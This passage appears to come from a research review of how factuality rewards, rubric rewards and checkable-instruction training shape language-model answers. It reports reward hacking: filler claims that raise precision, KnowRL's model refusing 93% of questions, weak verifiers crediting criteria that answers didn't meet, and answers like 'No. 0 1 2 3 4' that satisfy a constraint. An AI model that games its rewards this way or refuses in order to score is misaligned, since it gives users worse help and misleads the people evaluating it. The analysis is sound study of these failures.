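To compare models, Song and colleagues combine precision with recall. They calculate recall by dividing the number of supported claims by K, the median number of claims in answers to that type of question, and capping the result at 1. They acknowledge that this favors long answers, because a short answer that keeps to the point scores lower on recall when other models add side information. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a later paper on truth in long answers, calls this recall "helpfulness". If K were 10,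 the payroll answer with ten facts about the supplier would score 1 for helpfulness, and the one with three facts and the advice would score 0.3.

VeriScore doesn't check whether a claim is relevant. SAFE, an earlier tool, had a step that removed irrelevant claims, but Song and colleagues left it out of VeriScore because it made too many mistakes. In five texts with 211 claims, the step removed 11% of the claims, and more than half of those were relevant. Leaving it out kept relevant claims from being removed, but it also meant that a filler claim counted as much as any other.

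### What happens to advice

The instructions for the first step exclude advice, fictional stories and subjective opinions. This was meant to be fair to the models under test, since earlier tools tried to verify everything and could penalize a model for a hypothetical example. A recommendation such as "don't switch now" therefore neither lowers an answer's precision nor adds to its number of supported claims.

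A judgment that reads like a statement about the world is more likely to pass the first step and then fail the third. One claim in Song and colleagues' tests was that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation, but that doesn't establish that one solidified the other. Another claim was that Germany is keeping its competitive edge in a changing world, which a reader could only infer from many documents.

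Search results often neither support nor contradict a claim. When people checked 320 claims against search results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for less than 3%. The other 42% were inconclusive. Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged these with the inconclusive ones into a single category, "unsupported". A causal interpretation that no web page states therefore counts against an answer as much as a false date. Even after reading the full pages and searching again for 15 of the inconclusive claims, the researchers found support for only one and weak evidence against another.

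The payroll customer's answer would score even lower if the software checked it by web search rather than against her own documents. The end date and the leaving fee are in her contract, which isn't on the web. If the software extracted these two facts, it would count both as unsupported, although they are the ones she most needs.

### Meta's reward for true claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned VeriScore into a training reward. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already followed instructions. For each of about 3,000 questions, they sampled ten answers from the model and trained it to imitate the one with the highest precision. They then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more questions, with four answers to each. To make this practical, they cut VeriScore's time per answer from two minutes to less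 than five seconds.

The reward for an answer is

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term is almost the same as precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards detail. The third, weighted by μ, rewards relevance, and its W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. During training, the judge was the starting model, which also wrote the reference answer. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

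An early experiment had shown the need for the relevance term. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details about his work weren't readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but hardly mentioned Wildes.

The researchers then trained the model with different combinations of the three terms. They tested each trained version on six sets of fact-seeking questions, and GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, compared that version's answers with the starting model's. The last column gives the share of comparisons that the trained version won, so 50% means the two did equally well.

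| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
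| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Training on precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but the win rate fell below 50%. Adding a reward for detail produced the highest precision and the lowest win rate, 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that these answers made more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question, so the training had favored easily verified claims over useful ones.

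Replacing the detail term with the relevance term brought the win rate to 54.4%. Precision was 6.4 points lower than with the detail term, but less than two points lower than with the precision reward alone. In this experiment, a better reward removed the measured loss, but a strong detail term brought it back even with the relevance term in place.

### Who judged usefulness

Every win rate in the table comes from a model's judgments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no humans validated them, because checking long answers by hand is expensive. They also argue that even the best language models can't reliably tell whether a long answer is factual, which is why they didn't use a judge model to score factuality in training. The same weakness affects the win rates. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had a precision of 38%, compared with 51% for its non-reasoning counterpart, yet GPT-4o preferred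 QwQ's answers 68% of the time.

Some of the drop from 50% to 43.5% may therefore reflect the loss of false but impressive details. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the starting model invented a founder and a figure for annual emergency visits. The model trained with the relevance term left both out. A reader who knew the facts would welcome that, but a judge that couldn't check the details might prefer the answer that included them.

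This can't explain the gap between the detail reward and the relevance reward, because the two models made almost the same number of unsupported claims (10.5 and 10.8) but their win rates were 17.5 points apart. Precision can't explain it either. In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained the model on pairs of its own answers, chosen so that one was much more precise than the other. Its precision reached 67.8%, nearly the same as with the relevance reward, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

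The 54.4% win rate is less impressive than it looks. The relevance term rewards an answer when a language model judges it better than the starting model's, and the final evaluation makes the same comparison with a stronger judge, so some improvement was likely on any definition of quality the two judges share. The gain was also uneven, with win rates of 65% on one set of encyclopedia-like questions, 60% on biographies, and 50.4% on fact-seeking instructions from real users. For the instructions from real users, the safest conclusion is that the judge detected no loss of quality.

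### How padding can beat a better answer

If an answer makes ten claims and the search supports nine, the first term of the reward is 9/11, or 0.818. To show what the reward favors, the table compares this answer with two variations, each with and without the relevance bonus of 0.1.

| Answer | F | T | F/(T + 1) | With relevance bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of ten claims supported | 9 | 10 | 0.818 | 0.918 |
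| The same, plus a judgment counted as an unsupported claim | 9 | 11 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| The same ten claims, plus twenty true filler claims | 29 | 30 | 0.935 | 1.035 |

Twenty filler claims raise the score to 0.935, and a single judgment lowers it to 0.750. Even if the judge model gives the relevance bonus only to the plain answer, the padded answer still wins by 0.935 to 0.918, and fourteen filler claims would be enough for it to win. With the detail term at its higher weight (λ = 0.1, using natural logarithms), the padded answer gains another 0.110 on the plain one, which is more than the whole relevance bonus. That fits the last row of Meta's results, where the win rate fell back to 45.7%.

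The bonus can make a judgment worth including. If the answer beats the reference only with the judgment, adding it raises the score from 0.818 to 0.850. With two such judgments, the score would be 9/13 plus 0.1, or 0.792, so the model would score higher by leaving both out. An answer that already beat the reference without any judgment would lose 0.068 by adding one.

Padding an answer with another claim raises its expected score only if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the current score. For the answer above, filler would have to be supported more than 82% of the time, and a small model can't produce unlimited claims at that accuracy. This may be why a bonus of only 0.1 worked as well as it did. Training also compared only four answers to the same question, which presumably seldom differed by twenty filler claims.

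The incentive to write safe generalities is strongest when the model can make few true claims about the subject itself. Suppose it can make eight claims about an obscure person and only two are true. The score is 2/9, or 0.222. If it instead writes twenty true generalities about the person's profession, the score is 20/21, or 0.952. If it replies only that it doesn't know the person, it makes no claims and scores zero, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. The reply about Leon Wildes, with its pages of immigration law, is close to the kind of answer this scoring favors.

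### More detail helps with a different judge

Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) ran a similar experiment and got the opposite result for detail. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, they trained one model with FActScore, an earlier claim-by-claim measure of precision, and another with FActScore plus a reward for the number of claims. On LongFact, one of the six question sets that Meta used, the win rate over the starting model was 29.6% without the reward for claims and 70.3% with it. On a harder set, the rates were 30.2% and 61.5%.

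The two teams used different judges, which probably explains much of the difference. Meta's judge used a general template for comparing how well answers follow instructions. Baidu's judge, GPT-4.1, ranked answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, and an answer with more claims will usually look more comprehensive. Neither team told its judge to consider whether the answer helped users do what they wanted. The models also had different starting points, and readers may well want additional facts more when an answer is thin than when it is already full.

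Li and colleagues also tested a reward for truthfulness that included small terms for style, format and length but none for covering the subject. On questions drawn from Wikipedia topics, precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall fell from 0.66 to 0.37, so the model raised its score there by leaving out information. On LongFact and the harder set, the win rates were 36.8% and 15.3%, although the number of supported facts had hardly changed. The judge may have favored the competing answers for claims that were false.

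To fix this, they specified in advance which facts an answer should contain. For each question, they sampled eight answers from the starting model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and removed duplicates and unimportant items, which left about eleven facts. They then rewarded the model for covering this list of facts as well as for being truthful. Filler claims didn't increase the coverage reward because they weren't on the list. With this combined reward, the win rates were 94.6% and 65.5%.

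Such a list contains only statements that Wikipedia supports, so a list for the payroll question could include facts about the supplier but not the conclusion that switching now is a mistake. The method therefore discourages padding and the omission of relevant facts, but it does not reward the model for offering a judgment.

### Five methods on a common benchmark

Published gains from this kind of training may be fragile. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods, including Meta's, which they call FactGRPO. They first followed each paper's setup as closely as they could. Then they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method separately and tested the resulting models on biographies, users' fact-seeking instructions and two sets of short questions.

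None of the published results reproduced in full, and no method was substantially better than the untrained model on the common benchmark. Only two gains were significant. FactGRPO improved slightly on biographies after the researchers excluded irrelevant claims, and a method called FAITH improved by answering in a few words. Some results were better in the original setups, where the released model from FactAlign, another of the five methods, had a precision of 73.0%, compared with 67.5% for its starting model, and made about as many claims.

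A language model also labeled each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the question. About two fifths of the long answers contained filler claims, and FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of these claims. Amatya and colleagues conclude that a model can hack this reward with true but off-topic claims. In one example, from a run without the relevance term, the model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It said it had no information about him and explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward.

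The padding in an average answer is the number of supported claims minus the number of those that are relevant. Finding out whether training caused it requires measuring the untrained model too.

| Training | Supported claims per biography | Of which filler | Supported claims per user instruction | Of which filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 4.0 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 0.9 | 18.2 | 3.7 |
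| FactAlign | 11.7 | 1.3 | 18.1 | 3.7 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 1.3 | 20.8 | 3.9 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 1.1 | 17.6 | 4.4 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The untrained model padded its answers about as much as the trained ones did. After training, FactGRPO's biographies contained slightly less filler, and its answers to users' instructions contained slightly more. So these models are evidence that the reward allows filler, but not that training on the reward produced any. If anything, the filler counts are too high. Two of the researchers labeled a sample of 300 claims, and among the claims they labeled the same way, they confirmed only 55% of the language model's "irrelevant" labels.

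This doesn't show that Meta's reward avoids padding either, because the reproduction hardly trained the model. It ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and adjusted only a small add-on, called an adapter, instead of all the model's parameters. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718 in the original-setup run. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in Meta's paper. A model that hasn't learned to score higher is unlikely to have learned to pad. The best evidence on padding is still Meta's own comparison of rewards, which used a model as the judge. Each method also had only one training run on the common benchmark, and an 8-billion-parameter model knows much less than current leading systems, which could produce safe filler about almost anything.

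### Shorter answers, refusals and a loss of helpfulness

FAITH shows that a model can get the highest precision score while writing almost nothing. Its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model, yet their precision was 37.4%, the highest of any method and above the untrained model's 35.1%. A developer who looked only at precision would have chosen this model over all the others. Reinforcement learning did not cause the collapse in length, because the answers were already three words long after the imitation stage, which used short quiz answers.

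KnowRL's released model raised its score by refusing to answer. Its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining, so a model scores higher on average by declining unless its chance of being right is above two thirds. On 500 short factual questions, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but its refusal rate rose from 10% to 93% and its correct answers fell from nine to two. The reward doesn't always lead to this result, because in the researchers' own run of the full method, the model almost never refused during training.

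FLAME is the closest thing to a controlled test of helpfulness. It trains a 70-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers, ranked by precision for factual questions. The comparison model gets ordinary preference training without the precision ranking. When Amatya and colleagues retrained both, FLAME's biographies were somewhat more precise (54.2% against 51.6%), but a GPT-4 model rated its answers to general instructions better only 37.7% of the time. FLAME's developers had reported 51.2%, which would have meant that the extra truthfulness did not make the answers less helpful.

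The lower figure suggests a real trade-off, but the evidence isn't strong. FLAME's original reward models aren't public, so the 70-billion-parameter model graded its own answers for helpfulness in the retraining. The original judge was also no longer available, and there was only one run. However, results from the imitation stage, before any preference training, also suggest a trade-off. The version designed for factuality won 19.3% of comparisons against the ordinary preference-trained model, while the standard version won 26.1%.

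### Did the models give less advice?

None of these studies counted recommendations, forecasts or other judgments before and after training. Their questions also rarely called for any. Meta's training questions included why some materials conduct electricity better than others and what a DNS resolver does. A model could answer these perfectly without making a judgment, so even a complete count of its judgments would be weak evidence of how well it would help someone decide whether to change payroll suppliers.

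The reproduction contains one indirect clue. After being trained to imitate the precise answers that Meta's researchers had selected, the model wrote an average of 14.8 sentences in reply to a user instruction, down from 21.9. The number of verifiable claims fell much less, from about 29 to 25, so each sentence contained about 1.7 verifiable claims instead of 1.3. In biographies, which are mostly facts, the figure stayed at about 2.0.

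One would expect this if selecting for precision had removed sentences with nothing to check. Those would include advice, but also greetings, headings and closing pleasantries, which readers don't need. The model may also have learned a more compact style from the format of the examples. Imitation data for two of the other methods, FLAME and KnowRL, left the density almost unchanged.

VeriScore's first step marks the sentences from which it extracts no claim, which provides most of what a proper count would require. A researcher could collect those sentences from the same model before and after training and have people separate the advice and evaluations from the pleasantries. People would also need to sort the extracted claims the same way, because VeriScore counts a judgment phrased as a fact as an unsupported claim. Some of the questions would also have to call for a decision.

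## Scoring answers against checklists of criteria

Unlike a claim-by-claim check, a checklist can include a criterion that gives a model credit for advice. Such a checklist, called a rubric, lists weighted criteria for one question, and a verifier, usually another language model, judges whether an answer meets each one. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on questions that have no single right answer, such as what a patient should do about a symptom. When researchers at the data company Scale AI trained a small model this way, judges found that its medical answers met more of the criteria. But when the same judges compared answers without the rubric, they mostly preferred those from the model that hadn't been trained this way.

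### How a rubric produces a score

A developer could have the verifier give the whole answer a single pass-or-fail verdict. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works poorly for requests with several requirements. Suppose a user wants an answer in exactly three bullet points that names Paris and avoids the word "travel". An answer that meets two of these requirements fails, just like one that meets none, so training can't favor the better attempt. A checklist gives the better attempt two thirds of the reward.

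Averaging over many criteria also makes the score less noisy, because the verifier's mistakes partly cancel out. If the mistakes are independent and all criteria have equal weight, the standard deviation they cause in the score is at most 0.1 with 25 criteria and 0.5 with a single verdict. But incomplete answers now get partial credit. Dash and colleagues treat meeting every criterion as the ideal, so they don't examine whether an answer that meets them all is good.

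The Scale AI researchers, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

R = (Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)) / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights, which describe things an answer should contain. Σ₋ sums over those with negative weights, which describe faults, so an answer earns these points by avoiding those faults. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

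The table applies a made-up rubric to the payroll question. Answer A gives ten facts about the new supplier, while answer B gives three relevant facts and concludes that switching now is a mistake.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new supplier's price per employee | 3 | Yes | No |
| Names its security certificates | 2 | Yes | No |
| Lists the accounting software it works with | 2 | Yes | No |
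| States how long the present contract has to run | 2 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the fee for leaving early | 2 | No | Yes |
| Contains a false claim | −1 | No | No |
| **Score** | | **8/12 = 67%** | **5/12 = 42%** |

The verifier applied the rubric correctly. A wins because the rubric mostly covers general facts about a payroll supplier and gives B no points for its conclusion. But a rubric can reward a judgment. Adding a criterion worth 4 points, "recommends whether to switch now and gives a reason", would put B ahead by 9/16 to 8/16.

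But A could meet the new criterion by adding that the owner should switch because the new supplier is cheaper. It would then score 12/16, or 75%, despite giving bad advice. To prevent this, the criterion would have to be "advises against switching before the contract ends". Whoever wrote the rubric would have to decide first whether the owner should switch, and the verifier would only check that the answer agreed.

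### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

A rubric score can rise even when the answers haven't improved, either because the verifier gives an answer credit for something it doesn't contain or because the verifier correctly applies an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish between these two failures.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models that were not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers against the same rubrics. On the untrained model's answers, the strong verifier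 agreed with the majority of these judges on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept climbing after the judges' scores had leveled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the model had newly earned credit for. The share of these that all three judges rejected grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier in the same way.

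Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only one part of a criterion with several, implied what the criterion required them to state, or included something merely related to the requirement. In about 17% of cases, the main claim was present but the required reason, contrast or qualification was missing. So even the payroll criterion that asks for a recommendation with a reason might reward a recommendation alone.

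A model that grades itself can do even worse. When Dash and colleagues trained one model to both write answers and judge them, its compliance with instructions, as measured by a program, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, probably because it learned to mark almost every criterion as met.

A better verifier removes much of this problem. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their medical models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The untrained model scored 0.214. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong verifier finished at 0.316, close to its peak.

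### Higher scores and worse answers

The incomplete rubric remained a problem even with the strong verifier. On 500 medical questions, the three judges compared the untrained model's answers with those of the model trained under the strong verifier. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. Since the same three models made both comparisons, a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

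Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. They covered more of the subject but strayed further from the question, as one would expect if the reward favored material that is easy to add.

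The judges' instructions probably account for some of the decline. Judges had to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also had to base the correctness rating on the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. An answer three times as long could therefore lose points even if it was no less accurate per claim.

Other measurements suggest that this happened. Across training, answers that met more of the criteria for including something tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to those criteria (−0.01). The trained model also met slightly more of the rubric's correctness criteria (39.1% by weight, up from 36.2%). The drop of 0.85 points is therefore better evidence of more errors per answer than of a less reliable model. The extra errors still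 matter to a patient, who may act on any one of them.

Overall quality fell less with a stronger verifier. It dropped by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak one. (The table gives a slightly different figure, 1.02, for the strong medical run.) Even in the best case, science with the strong verifier, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model only 37.6% of the time.

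The disagreement also appeared on HealthBench, but was smaller. Excluding ties, judges using the physicians' rubrics preferred the trained model on 68% of questions, while judges without a rubric preferred the untrained one on 57%. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the physicians' rubrics give more weight to faults. That could explain the smaller gap in rubric scores, but not the smaller fall in quality, because the judges rated quality without a rubric and the model had not trained on the physicians' rubrics. Length is a more likely explanation, since answers to these questions became 1.7 times as long, rather than nearly 3 times.

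No person rated the overall quality of the answers. Medical and science experts had graded individual criteria on a separate set of answers, and the judges matched their grades about as well as experts usually match one another's. That agreement doesn't establish that patients would prefer the shorter answers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so some of the differences between runs could be chance.

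### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues think the medical rubrics were lopsided. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 questions into those that reward an answer for including something and those that require it to avoid a fault. The first kind carried 90.2% of the weight, and the second carried 8.6%.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight (%) | Met before training (%) | Met after training (%) |
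|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Lists several items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Avoids a specified fault | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| Contains no errors | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can add to almost any answer. Specific statements are harder to produce because the model must have learned the fact. Meeting a criterion that requires such a statement usually makes an answer more informative, so this kind of rubric has some value. But it doesn't penalize the other material a model adds to cover the list.

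By a rough calculation, the penalty for errors was weak. The rubrics averaged 26 criteria, so a criterion of average weight was worth nearly 4% of the reward, while all the criteria about errors together were worth 3.6%. A model could therefore lose all its credit for accuracy and make up for it by including one more item from the checklist.

The imbalance arises partly because the people and models that write rubrics can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead, ramble or sound too certain. The result resembles the filler claims that Meta's researchers found when they rewarded detail, except that a rubric rewards only the items it lists.

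The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Answers that met more criteria of presence were longer (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting criteria of absence was not correlated with length. Testing whether the imbalance caused the decline would require training the same model on rubrics with a different balance, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave for future work. They also didn't count recommendations or other judgments, so their results show that the model's answers became less relevant, but not that it gave less advice.

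### Dropping criteria at random

If a model learns tricks because the criteria never change, a developer can vary the criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly removed 30% or 50% of a question's criteria from the reward at each training step. They scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. A trick that always earned points under a fixed rubric then earned them only some of the time.

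They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub questions with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and tested them on other questions with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on difficult HealthBench questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together helped further.

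The ResearchQA results also suggest that training on a fixed rubric may have hurt answers most where they needed judgment. At step 600, the model trained with dropout met 55.9% of the criteria that asked for a comparison, while the model trained on full rubrics met 41.9%. For criteria about limitations, the figures were 64.8% and 52.4%. The gap was smaller for criteria that only asked for an example, at 63.4% and 59.5%, and giving an example takes less judgment than weighing alternatives or naming limitations. However, these results come from one training run per condition, and they compare two trained models rather than one model before and after training.

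Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and lost 21.5 points by step 600, while the run with half the criteria dropped lost 16.4 points. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better model than dropout did late in training.

Finding that peak usually requires an expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't need one. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' scores.

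Neither dropout nor early stopping adds anything the rubric lacks. Randomly removing criteria leaves the balance between those that check for presence and those that check for absence the same on average, and the stronger judge in the dropout experiments also graded against rubrics. The reported gains are therefore mostly evidence that dropout helps when the verifier makes mistakes. It is still unknown whether people, or judges without a rubric, would prefer the resulting answers.

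Giving more weight to selected criteria doesn't always improve results either. Yang and colleagues tested a method that favors the criteria on which a model's attempts differ most. It scored 27.0% on the HealthBench questions, below the 28.2% for the unchanged rubric.

### Finding the gaps before training

Another approach is to fix gaps in the rubric before a model can exploit them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a poor answer that meets every criterion. In separate steps, the same model confirms that the answer is defective and revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia therefore gets full marks until the revision adds a check on Paris's location.

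The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. They had hardly any more criteria. The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 everyday requests, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

Most of those comparisons used judges without a rubric, so they come closer to testing for the loss that Mahmoud and colleagues found. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares a model's answers to general requests with those of a reference model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 28.9% before training. Training raised it to 30.2% with one-attempt rubrics and to 33.6% with repaired ones.

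Even the unrepaired rubrics improved the answers in this experiment, so rubric rewards don't always make answers worse. The rubrics were also much shorter, averaging between four and five criteria in one of the test sets, and the training questions were different, but nobody has tested which of these differences matters. Yang and colleagues describe their evidence that the method reduces reward hacking as indirect. Wrongly confirming a defect could also introduce a bad criterion.

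Developers can also add criteria that penalize known faults, as a method called RIFL does with a fixed set. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding such criteria and updating rubrics during training as new faults appear, but they tested neither. In the payroll example, a penalty of 4 points for "includes facts that don't bear on the decision" would lower A from 67% to 50% and raise B from 42% to 56%. B would still score 56% without its conclusion, so the penalty discourages padding, but rewarding the advice would also require a positive criterion for it.

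### Instructions that a program can check

A program can check some criteria without judgment, such as how many words an answer has or whether it contains exactly five numbers, so a model can't pass these checks without complying. Developers use them to train models to follow instructions precisely, and several experiments measured how this training affected other qualities of the answers.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary requests with constraints of this kind attached, and rewarded it only for meeting the constraints. Its compliance rose sharply on IFBench, their collection of 58 new types of constraint, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped by more than a third. One overtrained model, given a problem about the best price for potted flowers and a list of words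 to include, repeated the words over and over without solving the problem.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of training with five model configurations and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well each answer dealt with the request itself. The table also includes each team's remedy.

| Experiment | Reward | Compliance on IFBench (%) | Quality of answers |
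|---|---|---|---|
| Pyatkin and colleagues | None (starting model) | 25.5 | 33.5% win rate |
| | Constraints only | 44.6 | 21.3% win rate |
| | Constraints and a preference model's score | 30 | 31.6% win rate |
| Yoon and colleagues, average of five | None (starting models) | 27.0 | 4.5 out of 10 |
| | Constraints only | 44.9 | 3.0 out of 10 |
| | Constraints and likelihood | 34.6 | 4.6 out of 10 |

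Some of the loss in quality may come from following the constraint itself. A recipe that never uses the same word twice, for example, is bound to be worse than an ordinary one. But quality also fell by an average of 1.26 points on requests where the model had already complied before training. The constraint alone can't explain that loss, because the model had previously met it with a better answer.

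Both remedies reward the answer itself as well as compliance with the constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on preferences, which serves much the same purpose as Meta's relevance term. Yoon and colleagues gave a bonus to answers that the starting model rated as plausible replies to the request alone. They had to cap the bonus because, without a limit, a small model learned to write long, repetitive, highly predictable text. With the cap, quality recovered fully, but the models kept less than half of the gain in compliance. With the preference reward, Tülu 3 kept about a quarter of its gain on IFBench.

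Increasing the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, was less effective than capping the bonus. When Yoon and colleagues tested this on the smallest model, compliance rose only from 22.2% to 23.0% at the penalty strength that fully preserved quality, compared with 28.8% for the capped bonus.

Released models show signs of the same problem. Yoon and colleagues compared three versions of OLMo 3, a family of open models, before and after reinforcement learning that included checkable constraints. In all three, compliance rose and quality fell, although the training covered other tasks too. Among leading models, those with higher compliance tended to give worse answers under constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation, which judges rated 9.3 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which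 scored 2.0 but would pass a benchmark that measures only compliance.

Training on constraints often shortens answers. *LIFT* (2026) reports that the median answer from a model trained on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints fell from 114 words to 18. A short answer has fewer chances to break a rule about repeated words. The medical rubrics made answers longer, and a long answer has more chances to mention an item on a list. A developer who watched only for padding would miss answers that had become too short.

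## AI agents on work that is hard to check

The experiments so far changed how developers scored a given kind of answer. Developers also choose which tasks to train on, and tasks that a program can score are the easiest to use. If training concentrates on those, a model could become excellent at fixing bugs but stay mediocre at deciding which bugs matter. The streetlight effect would then shape models' skills as well as their writing. This matters most for agents, which may work for hours before a person looks at the result.

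### Verifier's law and uneven ability

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a reason to expect AI agents to do worse on work that is hard to check, because its "law" says that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify. A bug fix with a good set of tests meets nearly all of the essay's five conditions for verifiability, since programmers agree on what a working fix is and a computer can check many fixes quickly and reliably. The exception is ranking solutions by quality, which a single pass or fail can't do, though averaging over many bugs gives a graded score. A memo on which research project to fund next does badly on all five conditions. Experts would disagree about it, reading it takes an hour, and the outcome may be unknown for years.

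Wei argues that reinforcement learning consists of many small adjustments, and that a fast, reliable check makes each one informative. He expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much more capable at verifiable tasks than at others. His evidence is that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years were easy to check, and that AI has solved most of them. But he observes that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. There is therefore no comparable set of hard-to-check benchmarks on which AI has failed.

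METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports the same pattern in its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in reimplementing software, finding security flaws or making code faster. They did significantly worse at strategic judgment.

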